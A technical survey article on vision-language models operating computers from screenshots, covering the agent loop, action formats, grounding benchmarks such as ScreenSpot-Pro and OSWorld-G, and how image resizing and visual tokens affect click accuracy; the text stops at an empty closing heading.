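# Vision-language models as computer-use agents: screenshot perception and reliable control of graphical interfaces

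## How an agent operates a computer from screenshots

A computer-use agent is a system that carries out tasks in software by issuing mouse and keyboard actions, usually after looking at screenshots. It is built around a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. The agent works through the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons, menus and icons that a person sees and clicks. In principle, it can operate any program a person can, even if the program's maker has built no special support for agents. At first, VLMs could describe a screenshot well but could not reliably identify where to click, and much of the research on these agents since 2023 has aimed at fixing this.

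### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user has a letter open in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, with the text cursor in the closing paragraph, and asks an agent to right-align that paragraph. The program that runs the agent captures the screen and sends the screenshot and the request to the model. The model replies with a command, in a fixed text format, to left-click the point 612 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 96 pixels from the top, where the Align Right button is. The program performs the click, waits perhaps half a second for Writer to redraw, and captures the screen again. The new screenshot shows the paragraph aligned to the right margin. The model replies with an ordinary sentence saying that the job is done, and the program stops because the reply contains no action.

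Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop". The model only produces text, which the surrounding program turns into mouse and keyboard events, typically inside a virtual machine or container to limit the damage from mistakes. The guide's sample loop stops after ten rounds so that a stuck agent doesn't keep spending money.

Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. The program runs them in order and skips the rest if one fails, because typed text goes to whatever the preceding click selected. Whether a reply contains one action or several, the model receives a series of still images. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compared this view to a flipbook, in which a notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots does not show up.

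### Inside the model

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their models, but open models share a common design, and the closed ones are probably similar.

The model first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. LLaVA, a simple open VLM from 2023, divided images of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch's contents and some of its surroundings. The encoder is itself a neural network, often already trained on pictures paired with captions.

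A projection layer converts these vectors to the length that the language model takes as input. In LLaVA the projection was a single matrix of trained weights. Later models use a small neural network, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (2024) also merges each two-by-two block of patches into one at this stage. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, each represent one small patch of the image and have the same form as the vectors for words.

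The language model takes in the visual tokens and the user's request as one sequence. It processes the whole input in a single pass, called prefill, and then generates its answer token by token, which is called decoding. Click positions are generated as text, like the rest of the answer. The model produced the "612" in the example because those digits were probable given the image, the request and its earlier output. Some designs don't generate tokens from left to right. *Towards GUI Agents* (Kumbhar, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several parallel passes, but still outputs coordinates as text.

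Anthropic estimates that a typical screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so a session with fifty screenshots can use 50,000 to 90,000 tokens, not counting text.

### The actions

The set of actions is small and differs little between companies. The examples below use the names and arguments in Anthropic's toolset, and the last column describes what OpenAI's sample code does on a Linux desktop.

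| Action | Example | What happens on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Click | `left_click`, coordinate [612, 96] | The pointer moves to the point and the button goes down and up |
| Double-click | `double_click`, coordinate [300, 410] | Two clicks follow each other about a tenth of a second apart |
| Drag | `left_click_drag`, from [200, 300] to [600, 300] | The button goes down at the start, the pointer travels, the button comes up |
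| Scroll | `scroll`, coordinate [500, 400], down, 3 | The pointer moves to the point and the wheel turns |
| Type | `type`, "Yours sincerely" | The characters go to whatever has the keyboard focus |
| Key press | `key`, "ctrl+r" | The keys go down together and come up again |
| Wait | `wait`, 2 seconds | Nothing, while a program loads |

Anthropic's full set has 17 actions, including separate ones for pressing and releasing the mouse button and one for enlarging part of the screen. OpenAI's has nine. Phones need a few others, such as a long press or a return to the home screen.

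Research models often write a more compact string. In the format that Kumbhar and colleagues use, a left click looks like this:

`lclick [42,180,120,250]`

The four numbers are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box around the target, given in normalised coordinates, which run from 0 to 1000 whatever the screen size. The centre of this box is (81, 215), so on a 1920 by 1080 pixel display the click lands about 156 pixels from the left and 232 from the top.

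### Finding the target, and the other two skills

Grounding means finding the place on a screenshot that an instruction such as "open the alignment menu" refers to. To test it, researchers collect screenshots, write an instruction for each, and record the bounding box of the correct element, the smallest rectangle that encloses it. The usual score is point-in-box accuracy, the share of predicted clicks that land inside the target's box. For N instructions, with predicted clicks (xᵢ, yᵢ) and boxes that run from lᵢ to rᵢ across and from tᵢ to bᵢ down:

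$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,l_i\le x_i\le r_i \ \text{and}\ t_i\le y_i\le b_i\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the Align Right button covers 600 to 624 across and 84 to 108 down, a click at (612, 96) scores 1, and so does one near the corner at (601, 85). A click at (626, 96), just past the right edge, scores 0, the same as a click on the far side of the screen. The score is a crude measure of distance, but it matches how software behaves, since a button responds to a click anywhere on it and ignores clicks outside it. Some tests are stricter. Kumbhar and colleagues take the centre of the predicted box as the click and also require the right type of action, so hovering over a button that needed a click counts as a failure.

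The alignment task requires more than grounding, which is finding where to act. The agent also has to know what to do. For instance, it needs to know that alignment applies to the paragraph holding the text cursor, and that Ctrl+R would work as well as the button. If it clicks Align Right while the cursor is in the wrong paragraph, it will align the wrong text even though it found the button. Grounding can fail too, since the agent can easily click the Justify button right next to Align Right by mistake.

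The program must then execute the action correctly, and an error at this step may come from outside the model. Anthropic's guide uses the example of a 1512 by 982 pixel screen, which exceeds its image limit of 1.15 million pixels. The program therefore shrinks the screenshot by a factor of about 0.88 before sending it and must divide the model's coordinates by the same factor afterwards. The point (612, 96) on the screenshot is (695, 109) on the screen. A program that skips the division clicks 83 pixels too far to the left, on another button, even though the model's answer was right. Point-in-box accuracy does not capture this error because it measures only whether the model located the target.

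Some agents use a modular system that divides the work between two models. A planner, often a large general-purpose model, decides what to do next and writes it as an instruction, such as "click the Align Right button". A grounding model, trained specifically for this task, then uses the instruction and a screenshot to find the coordinates to click.

A native agent is a single model trained to plan, locate elements on the screen and act, without a separate grounding model. Claude works this way in the example above, choosing the button and giving its position in the same reply.

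Both arrangements have problems. In *OmegaUse*, a report from the Chinese company Baidu on its agent, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe that errors accumulate across the parts of a modular system and that such systems often need extensive manual engineering. Native agents avoid the handover between parts but are harder to train stably. The Baidu team took an intermediate approach, training one model for grounding and another for choosing steps so that the two kinds of learning would not interfere with each other.

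### Why use pixels at all

Operating systems and browsers already expose an accessibility tree, a structured list of the interface elements on display, which screen readers use. In a well-maintained tree, the Align Right button appears with its name, role, and exact position and size, so a program could press it without a screenshot.

The quality of the tree depends on the developer. Icon buttons often lack names, and custom controls may be missing entirely. Some web applications draw their whole interface on a canvas, a single drawing surface, and the buttons painted there are missing from the tree unless the developer adds a description. Remote-desktop software displays a live image of another computer's screen, and the local tree generally includes nothing inside that window. A screenshot-based agent can still see the controls in all these cases, as a person can.

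Trees can also be wrong about the elements they do list. Zhang and colleagues pooled six public datasets of labelled interface elements, about 1.66 million examples in total, and judged that nearly 40% had substantial faults, including boxes that did not line up with the element and descriptions that fitted more than one element. The faults were especially common where labels were generated automatically from web page code or accessibility trees, because the recorded position of an element no longer matched where it was drawn. The 40% figure applies to training data, but errors in the trees an agent reads while operating a computer have the same cause.

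Screenshots also have a practical advantage, since every platform can produce them. Each platform has its own kind of tree, so a model built around one does not transfer easily to another. Many agents use both screenshots and trees when both are available.

### From Pix2Struct to Operator, 2023 to January 2025

Earlier models for understanding interfaces relied on this sort of platform data, such as Android's internal list of screen elements. *Pix2Struct* (Lee, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) worked from pixels alone. The researchers took 80 million screenshots of web pages, masked half the text in the part of each page to be read, and trained a model to write out a simplified version of the HTML code behind that part, including the masked words. They then trained the model further for particular tasks, such as picking out the interface element that a phrase describes. For that task, they drew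 a box around each candidate element in turn and the model answered "true" or "false", so it still needed to be given the boxes.

CogAgent, published at the end of 2023, came closer to an agent than earlier work. It introduced a large collection of interface images and on-screen text, and a model whose image encoder has two branches. SeeClick then trained a model directly to locate interface elements from an instruction.

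In *Introducing computer use* (2024), Anthropic announced the first computer-use product from a major AI company, which it released as a public beta for developers on October 22, 2024. Anthropic said it trained the model to count pixels from the edges of the screen to the target, and called accurate counting critical. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, but the model generalized to other software faster than the company expected. It could not yet perform dragging actions.

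OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the underlying model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. It received only the browser's pixels as input and acted through a virtual mouse and keyboard. In one published trial, similar to the letter in the example, the agent had to format a short text in an online editor and align the last sentence to the right. It succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts. OpenAI attributed the failures to unfamiliar controls and imprecise text editing.

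### What is in use in late 2026

Computer use has since moved from separate preview models into the companies' main ones. OpenAI shut down its dedicated preview model on July 23, 2026, according to Browserless' *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, and computer use is one of the main selling points of GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Anthropic's current toolset is generally available on its newer Claude models, and Google offers the same loop with its Gemini 3 family. On October 1, GitHub (2026) added desktop control to its Copilot assistant on macOS and Windows in public preview, partly for old software that Copilot can't operate any other way. Copilot reads both an application's accessible content and the image on the screen.

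The form of the action is also changing. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short programs to control the mouse and keyboard, with the list of single actions as an alternative. A program can include loops and conditions, so it can replace many rounds of the cycle. In its desktop example, OpenAI still instructs the model to inspect a screenshot first and use coordinates from it, so grounding is still needed.

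Opinions differ on how mature computer-using AI is. Furze (2026), an education consultant who tried the autumn's models, concludes in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that the problem is mostly solved. In the same week, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that most people did not yet use such AI regularly in their work. Anthropic's guide, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, still warns developers that Claude may get specific coordinates wrong.

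## How far locating things on a screen has lagged behind visual reasoning

Researchers can measure point-in-box accuracy on fixed screenshots, without running an agent. Five test sets for this appeared in 2024 and 2025. They differ mainly in target size and in how much knowledge it takes to recognise the targets.

### ScreenSpot and its corrected version

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot, which has more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites, and over 1,200 instructions. Annotators picked commonly used apps, wrote the instructions and drew boxes around the targets. ScreenSpot separates text targets from icons and other controls without text.

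The first scores, now out of date, show how poor localisation once was. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's image-reading model, hit 16.2% of the targets. Qwen-VL, an open model whose training had included locating objects in photographs, hit 5.2%. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to the dense text and many icons on a screen, which photographs don't have. They trained Qwen-VL further on about a million examples, many of them from web pages and phone screens, and the resulting model, SeeClick, scored 53.4%. In desktop software it hit 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of the icons. To find an icon, a model must already know what the picture stands for, because the name isn't written on it as it is on a text button.

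Some of the errors came from ScreenSpot itself. Zhiyong Wu, Zhenyu Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, found misspelt instructions, instructions for elements that weren't in the screenshot, and boxes in the wrong place. They released a corrected version, ScreenSpot-V2, with the same number of questions. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, later ran the same models on both versions. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model with about 4 billion parameters, rose from 87.8% to 90.6%. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, a model of the same size specialised for interfaces, rose from 90.7% to 93.2%. The corrections removed about a quarter of each model's apparent mistakes.

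ScreenSpot-V2 is now too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) lists several models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that score between 90% and 93%. With roughly 1,270 questions, the choice of questions can shift scores at that level by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so much of the ranking is noise. Models with similar scores can also differ widely on a harder test. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GUI-Swift-4B, a fast model, scored 89.0% on ScreenSpot-V2, only four points behind GUI-Owl, but on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro it scored 29.2% and GUI-Owl 66.1%.

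### Professional software at full resolution

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is that harder set, built from real working screens. It has 1,581 targets, each in its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, plus everyday tasks on Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience of the software used a shortcut key to capture screens during their normal work and labelled the targets on the spot. At least two annotators reviewed each example.

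The average target in Li and colleagues' benchmark covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a 2560 by 1440 pixel screen, those areas equal squares about 51 and 272 pixels wide. The difference is partly because many ScreenSpot images are crops of a larger screen, so targets take up more of the image. Li and colleagues kept the whole screen, including both monitors where an expert used two. They also switched off display scaling, the setting that enlarges menus and icons on sharp monitors.

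When the benchmark was released in January 2025, the best model, the specialised OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9% overall, with 28.1% on text and 4.0% on icons. GPT-4o, a strong general model at the time, scored 0.8%, which was better than random clicking but too low to operate an interface. Random clicking would score 0.07%, the average share of the screen that a target covers.

In a further experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o predicted which part of the screen held the target and which controls would be next to it. OS-Atlas-7B located those areas, and the search continued inside enlarged crops. Together the two models scored 48.1%. Most of the gain over 18.9% probably came from cropping, since OS-Atlas-7B reached 40.2% without GPT-4o by making a guess and then trying again on the area around it. The remaining eight points or so suggest that GPT-4o could describe quite well in words where a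 button ought to be, even though it couldn't give the coordinates.

### Ordinary screens and harder instructions

In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) criticize ScreenSpot-Pro too, arguing that its extreme resolutions rarely occur in ordinary computing and make the test artificially hard. Their own test, OSWorld-G, has 564 samples, using screens of 1280 by 720 and 1920 by 1080 pixels from recorded runs of agents on OSWorld, a test of whole tasks on a live machine. Each sample took about half an hour to label. The table gives the types of task and the scores of Seed1.5-VL, which did best overall with 62.9%. The counts add up to more than 564 because one sample can belong to several types.

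| Task type | Samples | Example | Seed1.5-VL, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 268 | Select "As Attachment" | 73.9 |
| Element recognition | 337 | Click the ellipse icon | 66.7 |
| Layout understanding | 252 | Close the top notification bar | 69.6 |
| Fine-grained manipulation | 154 | Put the cursor between a certain word and number | 47.0 |
| Refusal | 54 | Open Firefox, when no Firefox icon is on the screen | 18.5 |

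The 54 refusal samples test whether a model will decline an impossible instruction, and most of the models never did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, refusing 21 (38.9%). Xie and colleagues trained their own models on over 2.6 million examples of instructions paired with the wrong screenshot, but these models still refused only 4 times. An agent built on a model that doesn't refuse will click on something even when its planner asks for an element that isn't there.

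Xie and colleagues also rewrote every instruction so that it required no knowledge of the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Scores generally went up, so some of the errors on these grounding tests come from not knowing which control to use rather than from failing to locate it.

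*UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 open-source desktop applications, with an average of 71 labelled elements on each screen. It tests whether models can find an element from three kinds of instruction. A basic instruction names the element, a functional one describes its purpose ("save the current document"), and a spatial one gives its position relative to another element ("What is directly above the 'Exit' button?"). There are 1,772 basic, 1,772 functional and 1,935 spatial instructions. UI-TARS-72B, a large open model trained to operate interfaces, had the highest average score, 25.5%, with 31.4% on basic instructions and 14.7% on spatial ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 8.3%. UI-Vision also has separate tests of finding whole regions, such as a group of formatting tools, and of predicting an agent's next action.

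UI-TARS-72B's scores varied widely across the four test sets, from 90.3% on ScreenSpot-V2 to 57.1% on OSWorld-G, 38.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 25.5% on UI-Vision. The objection about extreme resolutions therefore has some force, but resolution can't explain all the errors, because OSWorld-G uses ordinary screens and the model still missed more than four in ten targets. OpenAI's Operator improved even less on the smaller screens, from 36.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro to 40.6% on OSWorld-G.

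### Reasoning and localisation in the same models

Comparing the two abilities requires scores for both from the same general models. Google DeepMind published these scores with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The reasoning test, MMMU-Pro, has university-level questions about images such as diagrams, charts and medical scans.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, % | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
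| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 72.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 3.5 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 11.4 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 |

The last column is only a rough measure because the two tests have different scales. MMMU-Pro is multiple choice, so guessing earns some marks, while random clicking earns almost none on the localisation test. Differences between models are more informative. The four models' reasoning scores differ by up to 13 points, and their localisation scores by up to 69. GPT-5.1 was second in reasoning and last in localisation. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning rose by 13 points and localisation by 61. It seems clear that a model can become good at one without becoming good at the other, and that Google greatly improved localisation within a single generation.

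Gemini 3 Pro also outscored the specialist models on ScreenSpot-Pro. According to The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*, the previous leader was Holo2, a model built for navigating interfaces, with 66.1%.

### One model with scores of 3.5% and 64.2%

GPT-5.1's score in that table is suspect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a few weeks later, it reported ScreenSpot-Pro scores of 86.3% for the new model and 64.2% for GPT-5.1, as listed in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 is 61 points higher than Google's.

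A difference this large can come from the harness, the program that gives a model the test and scores its answers. Coordinate formats are easy to mix up. Suppose the target is at (3000, 1500) on a screen of 5120 by 2880 pixels, the largest size in ScreenSpot-Pro. A model that uses the 0 to 1000 scale would correctly answer (586, 521). If the harness treats those numbers as pixels, it records a click about 2,600 pixels from the target. Every answer from that model would fall in the top-left 7% of the screen, and its score would be close to zero however accurately it located the targets.

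Shrinking a screenshot causes trouble because it blurs small targets and because the harness, like an agent's program, has to scale the model's answer back up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* shows how much image handling can matter, though on OSWorld-Verified, a test of whole tasks. OpenAI had reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the same model scored 74.0% with a new setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution.

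Tool use could also explain the difference between the two ScreenSpot-Pro figures for GPT-5.1. A model that can run Python code can crop part of the screenshot, enlarge it and look again. Both figures could be right if the model scored 3.5% with one look at a shrunken image and 64.2% when it was free to crop. The two tables aren't enough to confirm this. The Decoder's list marks the chart-reading test "w/ Python" but has no note for ScreenSpot-Pro, and Google's table doesn't state a tool setting for ScreenSpot-Pro either.

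A company has less reason to track down such faults when it tests a competitor's model. Google had good reason to run its own models properly, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence than GPT-5.1 that the gap was real. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on reasoning. On localisation, it scored 11.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 45.2% on the ordinary screens of OSWorld-G, where Xie and colleagues tested it. The gap for a leading general model in mid-2025 was therefore between about 23 and 57 points, depending on how dense the screen was.

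Smaller differences in procedure add a few points of uncertainty to most comparisons. *GUI-Libra* (2026) counts 1,555 tasks in ScreenSpot-Pro instead of 1,581, and the missing 26 could change a score by up to 1.6 points. The official ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, while Anthropic lets its models reason at length and averages five runs. Tests of whole tasks also have faults. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 recorded failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

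### The newest figures

Claude's tool setting is known because Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical report released with the model in 2026, gives ScreenSpot-Pro scores with and without Python. It also gives both scores for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. CharXiv Reasoning is a convenient comparison because Google and OpenAI have reported it too. The GPT figures below are OpenAI's own, and *Introducing GPT-5.2* confirms that the models had Python for CharXiv.

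| Model | Tools | ScreenSpot-Pro, % | CharXiv Reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not stated | 72.7 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Python for CharXiv, not stated for ScreenSpot-Pro | 64.2 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Python for CharXiv, not stated for ScreenSpot-Pro | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 79.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Python | 87.6 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 82.3 | 80.5 |
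| Claude Opus 4.8 | Python | 87.9 | 89.9 |

On these tests, the gap has closed for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Without tools, Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher on finding small controls than on reasoning about charts, though the difference is within the margin of error. The gap has probably closed for GPT-5.2 too, with the reservation about tools. Its MMMU-Pro score, 79.5% without tools according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, is below its ScreenSpot-Pro score. Gemini 3 Pro still scored about nine points lower on locating things on a screen than on visual reasoning.

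Claude improved quickly. All Things How, a technology site, lists Opus 4.6 at 69.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, ten points below its successor, Opus 4.7. Access to Python adds 8 points to Opus 4.7's score and between 5 and 6 to Opus 4.8's. The score with Python measures whether a model can find a target by searching for it, while the score without Python measures whether it can find the target from the screenshot as supplied. Both scores are relevant in practice, because an agent may have a zoom action, as Claude's does, but each extra look takes time. It doesn't make sense to rank one company's score with tools against another's without them.

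The gap also looks small because both tests are getting easy for the best models, and two scores near the top of their scales can't be far apart. Anthropic writes that CharXiv is close to saturation once one allows for wrong labels and unanswerable questions. A newer test, Chartography, requires exact readings from 100 specialised types of chart. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 scored 17.0% on this test without tools and 75.0% when it could crop the image and run code. Opus 5 scored 29.6% and 83.0%. So Opus 4.8 could find a tiny button without help four times in five but could read off a precise chart value less than one time in five. Precise seeing is still hard for these models, and on this comparison visual reasoning lags behind localisation.

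It is harder to tell how accurately the companies' newest models locate things on a screen, because the companies have largely switched to other tests. Anthropic's four image-related benchmarks for Opus 5 don't include ScreenSpot-Pro, and neither do Google's tables for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4. There appears to be no published score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. For computer use, Google DeepMind now reports OSWorld-2.1, another test of whole tasks, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81.5%, GPT-6 Astra 80.9% and Claude Opus 5.5 87.2%. Models that finish this many tasks probably click accurately, but the scores don't show how often the first click hits its target, because an agent can often recover from a missed click or use the keyboard instead.

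Even a high ScreenSpot-Pro score leaves some of the earlier weaknesses untested. Li and colleagues made sure that every instruction has exactly one target, so a model can score well without being able to recognise an impossible request. The benchmark also wasn't designed to isolate spatial instructions, which were the hardest type in UI-Vision.

Dense screens remain a clear weakness for small open models. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B without interface-specific training. It scored 90.6% on ScreenSpot-V2 but 55.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 56.7% on OSWorld-G. Size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because their specialised model PixelOne-Pro, also with 4 billion parameters, averaged 80.6% across those three benchmarks and the original ScreenSpot, compared with 72.5% for Qwen3.5-4B.

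## What a screenshot loses before the model reads it

Models struggle with dense screens partly because screenshots lose detail before the language model processes them. A 4K monitor shows 3840 by 2160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. Many models receive a smaller copy of that image, which the vision encoder then compresses into a few thousand visual tokens or fewer. The language model can't recover detail lost in either step, however well it reasons.

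### From the display to visual tokens

The program that runs the agent first captures the screen. The capture can have more pixels than the mouse's coordinate system has units. On a Mac with a Retina display, each unit of mouse position usually corresponds to two captured pixels horizontally and two vertically. Anthropic says a capture from a 16-inch MacBook Pro is 3456 by 2234 pixels.

Next, either the agent's program shrinks the screenshot before sending it, or the model provider's server shrinks it on arrival. Each pixel of the smaller image blends several original ones, so a thin line between two buttons can fade into the background. The choice of resizing algorithm seems to matter little. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports identical results from several common ones.

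The encoder then cuts the image into patches and merges neighbouring ones. The open model Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each two-by-two block, so one visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026, *AdaGround*). The vector for each square has the same length whether the square is blank or contains parts of four toolbar buttons.

### A 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen

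An icon 24 pixels wide and 24 high fills 576 of a 4K screen's 8,294,400 pixels. That is 0.007% of the screen, a tenth of the average target's share in ScreenSpot-Pro. If the program shrinks the screenshot from 3840 to 1568 pixels on its long side, a common limit, the icon's width falls to 9.8 pixels. The icon then covers about a tenth of the 32-by-32-pixel area that one token represents, so the vector that represents the icon also represents whatever surrounds it.

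Shrinking the screenshot also makes the icon harder to click. A one-pixel error in the smaller image becomes about 2.4 pixels on the screen, so a click aimed at the icon's centre can be off by less than 5 pixels in that image before it misses, compared with 12 in the full-size screenshot.

Wang and colleagues measure a target's size in tokens, which allows comparison between screens of different resolutions. They define the token span as

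$$\sigma=\frac{s\,k}{p}$$

where s is the length of the target's shorter side in screen pixels, k is the scaling factor, and p is the side of the square that one token covers. The icon's span is 24 × 0.408 / 32, or about 0.31, on the small image and 0.75 on the full-size screenshot. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rises steeply up to a span of about three tokens and much more slowly after that. Small targets are often also icons without text, so their size may not be the only reason models miss them. Still, the finding suggests that full resolution isn't enough for this icon. It would need to be four times as wide to span three tokens, which is why enlarging a crop can help even a model that accepts full-size screenshots.

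### Why photographs survive shrinking better

Shrinking a screenshot can make its letters run together, because their strokes are only one or two pixels wide. A dog in a photograph is still obvious at a third of the size, since it typically spans many tokens and neighbouring pixels of its fur look much alike. Many controls are also nearly identical, so shrinking can make them hard to tell apart. In Writer, the Align Right and Justify icons both consist of short horizontal lines and differ only in where some of the lines begin. At 9.8 pixels wide, that difference may be only a slightly lighter shade in a few pixels.

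Screens also have large empty areas, and a regular grid of patches uses as many tokens for a blank page margin as for an equal area of crowded toolbar. Some research models are designed to avoid this. Wang and colleagues mention FocusUI (2026), which learns to select visual tokens while preserving their positions.

A screen's layout survives better than its fine detail. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested models on 994 questions about spatial relations between interface elements, such as which button is to the left of another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 22.0% on the original images, 16.7% on heavily blurred ones, and 6.5% on a blank canvas. Blurring evidently left much of the information the model used. However, 704 of the questions use artificially drawn screens, and the model did poorly even on sharp images, so the result doesn't show that blur would be harmless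 on a real toolbar full of similar icons.

### What full resolution costs

If each token covers a 32-by-32-pixel square, the full 4K screenshot needs 120 columns and 68 rows, or 8,160 tokens. The small version, 1568 by 882 pixels, needs 49 columns and 28 rows, or 1,372 tokens. A session of fifty screenshots uses about 408,000 tokens at full size and 69,000 at the smaller size.

The extra tokens slow down prefill. The work of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens, so six times as many tokens require about 35 times as much work. Most of the language model's other work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. In a model with several billion parameters, this proportional work is usually most of the total at these lengths, so the overall increase is closer to six times than to 35. The increase can be steeper in the vision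 encoder because it processes all 32,400 of the full screenshot's patches before merging them.

Tian and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per target for GUI-Swift-4B, which limits the number of visual tokens, and 0.32 seconds for PixelOne-Pro-4B, which reads the screenshot at native resolution. Both models have about 4 billion parameters and find the target in a single pass, without writing coordinates token by token, so PixelOne-Pro-4B's extra visual tokens probably explain much of the difference. Over fifty clicks, the difference would add up to ten seconds.

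### Encoder designs for large images

The simplest encoders accept only one small image size. In a screenshot shrunk to LLaVA's 224 by 224 pixels, the 24-pixel icon would be 1.4 pixels wide, and no training could make it recognisable.

CogAgent kept a 224-pixel input for the general view and added a smaller encoder for a 1120-by-1120-pixel version, in which the icon would have been about 7 pixels wide. The larger version has 6,400 patches, which would have made the language model's input very long. CogAgent therefore left them out of the main sequence and gave the language model's layers access to them through cross-attention, a separate and narrower connection. Later models mostly solved the problem without a second encoder.

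Tiling cuts a large image into pieces that the encoder can handle, often with a small overview of the whole image. This lets developers reuse an encoder trained on small images, but the edge of a tile can cut a control in half. Tiling also doesn't guarantee full resolution. According to OpenAI's image guide, an image sent to GPT-5.1 is first scaled to fit within a 2048-pixel square, then reduced again if its shorter side is still over 768 pixels, and then divided into tiles of 512 by 512. A 4K screenshot ends up at 1365 by 768 pixels, covered by six tiles, and an icon that was 24 pixels wide shrinks to 8.5.

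With native dynamic resolution, which Alibaba's Qwen line adopted with Qwen2-VL, a larger screenshot yields more patches, and therefore more tokens, up to a limit the developer sets. The encoder gives each patch a positional encoding, a set of numbers that indicates the patch's row and column in the image.

Using more image patches can make their positional information less reliable. In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the positional encodings in two Qwen2.5-VL models. The average distance between predicted points fell from between 0.40 and 0.44 of the image's diagonal to about 0.16. Random points would have been about 0.52 apart, so the models were defaulting to a few locations. Tao and colleagues saw similar clusters of errors on high-resolution images without shuffling, and they take this as a sign that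 large images weaken the positional signal. The similarity supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, since tiny targets could also make a model default to a few locations.

### How much accuracy depends on resolution

The most direct test is Microsoft's *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025), which trained six models on a fixed training budget, varying model size and the number of image tokens. With few tokens, the models couldn't perceive small objects and scored lower. Increases beyond about 2,000 tokens brought little benefit. On ScreenSpot-V2, neither token count nor model size made a significant difference.

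That last result fits the screenshots in ScreenSpot-V2. According to *GUI-Libra*, most of them are below 2560 by 1440 pixels, and their targets tend to be large. The 2,000-token level shouldn't be taken as a general limit, because the number of tokens a model needs depends on how small the targets are. If 2,000 tokens were spread over a 4K screen, each would cover a square 64 pixels wide, which is much larger than the 24-pixel icon.

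Models that limit their tokens do much worse on dense screens. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GUI-Decisions-2B fell from 79.2% on ScreenSpot-V2 to 14.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, an even steeper drop than GUI-Swift-4B's. Qwen3.5-4B, which has no such limit in their description, lost far less. The drops may have causes besides resolution, since both weaker models also choose positions from a fixed set of coordinate ranges, which cover more pixels on a larger screen, and had relatively little training data.

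Moderate resizing seems to do less harm. *ToolTok* (2026) reports that all the models it tested usually scored only slightly lower on resized screenshots than on the originals. Overall, the evidence suggests that resolution matters a great deal until the smallest relevant controls are legible, and not much after that. Anthropic similarly warns against screenshots smaller than 960 by 540 pixels, where small controls lose too much detail, and found that Claude Opus 4.7 did noticeably better at 1920 by 1080 than at 1280 by 720.

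### Image limits and how they changed in 2026

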